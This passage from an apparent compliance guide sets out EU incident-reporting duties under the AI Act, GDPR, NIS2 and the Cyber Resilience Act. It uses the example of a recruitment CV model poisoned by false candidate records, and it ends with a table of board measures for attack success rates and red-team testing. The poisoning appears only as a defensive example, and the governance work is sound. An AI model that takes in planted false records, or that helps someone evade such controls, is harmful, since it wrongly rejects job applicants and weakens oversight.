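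This duty may not yet apply to recruitment software. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the rules that make recruitment software high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. The supplier should get legal advice and prepare to report in the meantime. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template that the supplier can use for practice.

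The employer, as the deployer, must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident, and then the authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the draft guidance, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, for example because the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours. The employer therefore needs an emergency contact at the provider who can be reached at weekends.

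The GDPR may not require a report of this incident. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. If the agency broke into another agency's account and changed the records there, that is clearly a breach. If it lied about its own candidates through its own account, that probably isn't a breach, although the false records may break the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. The employer should write down its reasoning either way. If it has to report the incident, it can provide the details in stages.

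NIS2 may apply to the supplier, which runs a cloud service, even if it doesn't cover the employer. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. It's debatable whether 600 lost interviews would qualify.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The Act probably doesn't cover the CV model while it is a cloud service.

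Chatzitheodorou, in *Four clocks, one incident*, warns that the first report may become the official record against which authorities judge all later ones. The employer is therefore safer writing "we found 70 false records on 3 July" than "an agency attacked us". In medical technology, her example, the data centre often learns of a problem before the organisations that have to explain it. The CV model's supplier might likewise notice a problem first, so the contract should require it to alert the employer within a day. The two should agree on the facts before either sends a report, as long as this doesn't make them miss a deadline.

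These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on simpler reporting (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want each country to have a single entry point for reports (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, and the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks have paused because of divisions in the largest political group. Companies have to follow the existing deadlines until a new law takes effect.

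### Measures for the board

A board needs a few numbers that show whether the controls work, but each of them can mislead:

| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, with its interval | 3% (1.6% to 5.6%) | Adding 300 easy attacks that all fail would halve the rate to 1.5% |
| Share of important models tested since their last change | 24 of 25 | The untested one may be the most dangerous, and unregistered models don't count |
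| Share of planted false records that staff find | 18 of 20 | The interval is 70% to 97%, and staff may be more careful when they expect a test |
| Time needed to restore a clean model in an exercise | Two days | The exercise starts after someone has noticed the attack, which took six months in the example |
| People wrongly rejected because of attacks or controls | 600 | A company that never reviews its decisions will report zero |
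| Risk acceptances past their end date | None | Managers can keep extending the dates |

The number of recorded incidents is a poor measure on its own. It may fall because attacks have stopped or because staff have stopped noticing them, and it will probably rise when monitoring improves. Managers whose bonuses depend on a low number have a reason to record an attack as model drift.

The board can reduce these problems by having someone outside the security team choose the attacks, and by asking for the number of trials and the model version next to each percentage. It should also get the fixed and adaptive test results separately. If the main figure, from the fixed test, stays at 3% every year while the adaptive tester gets in more quickly each time, the control is getting weaker.
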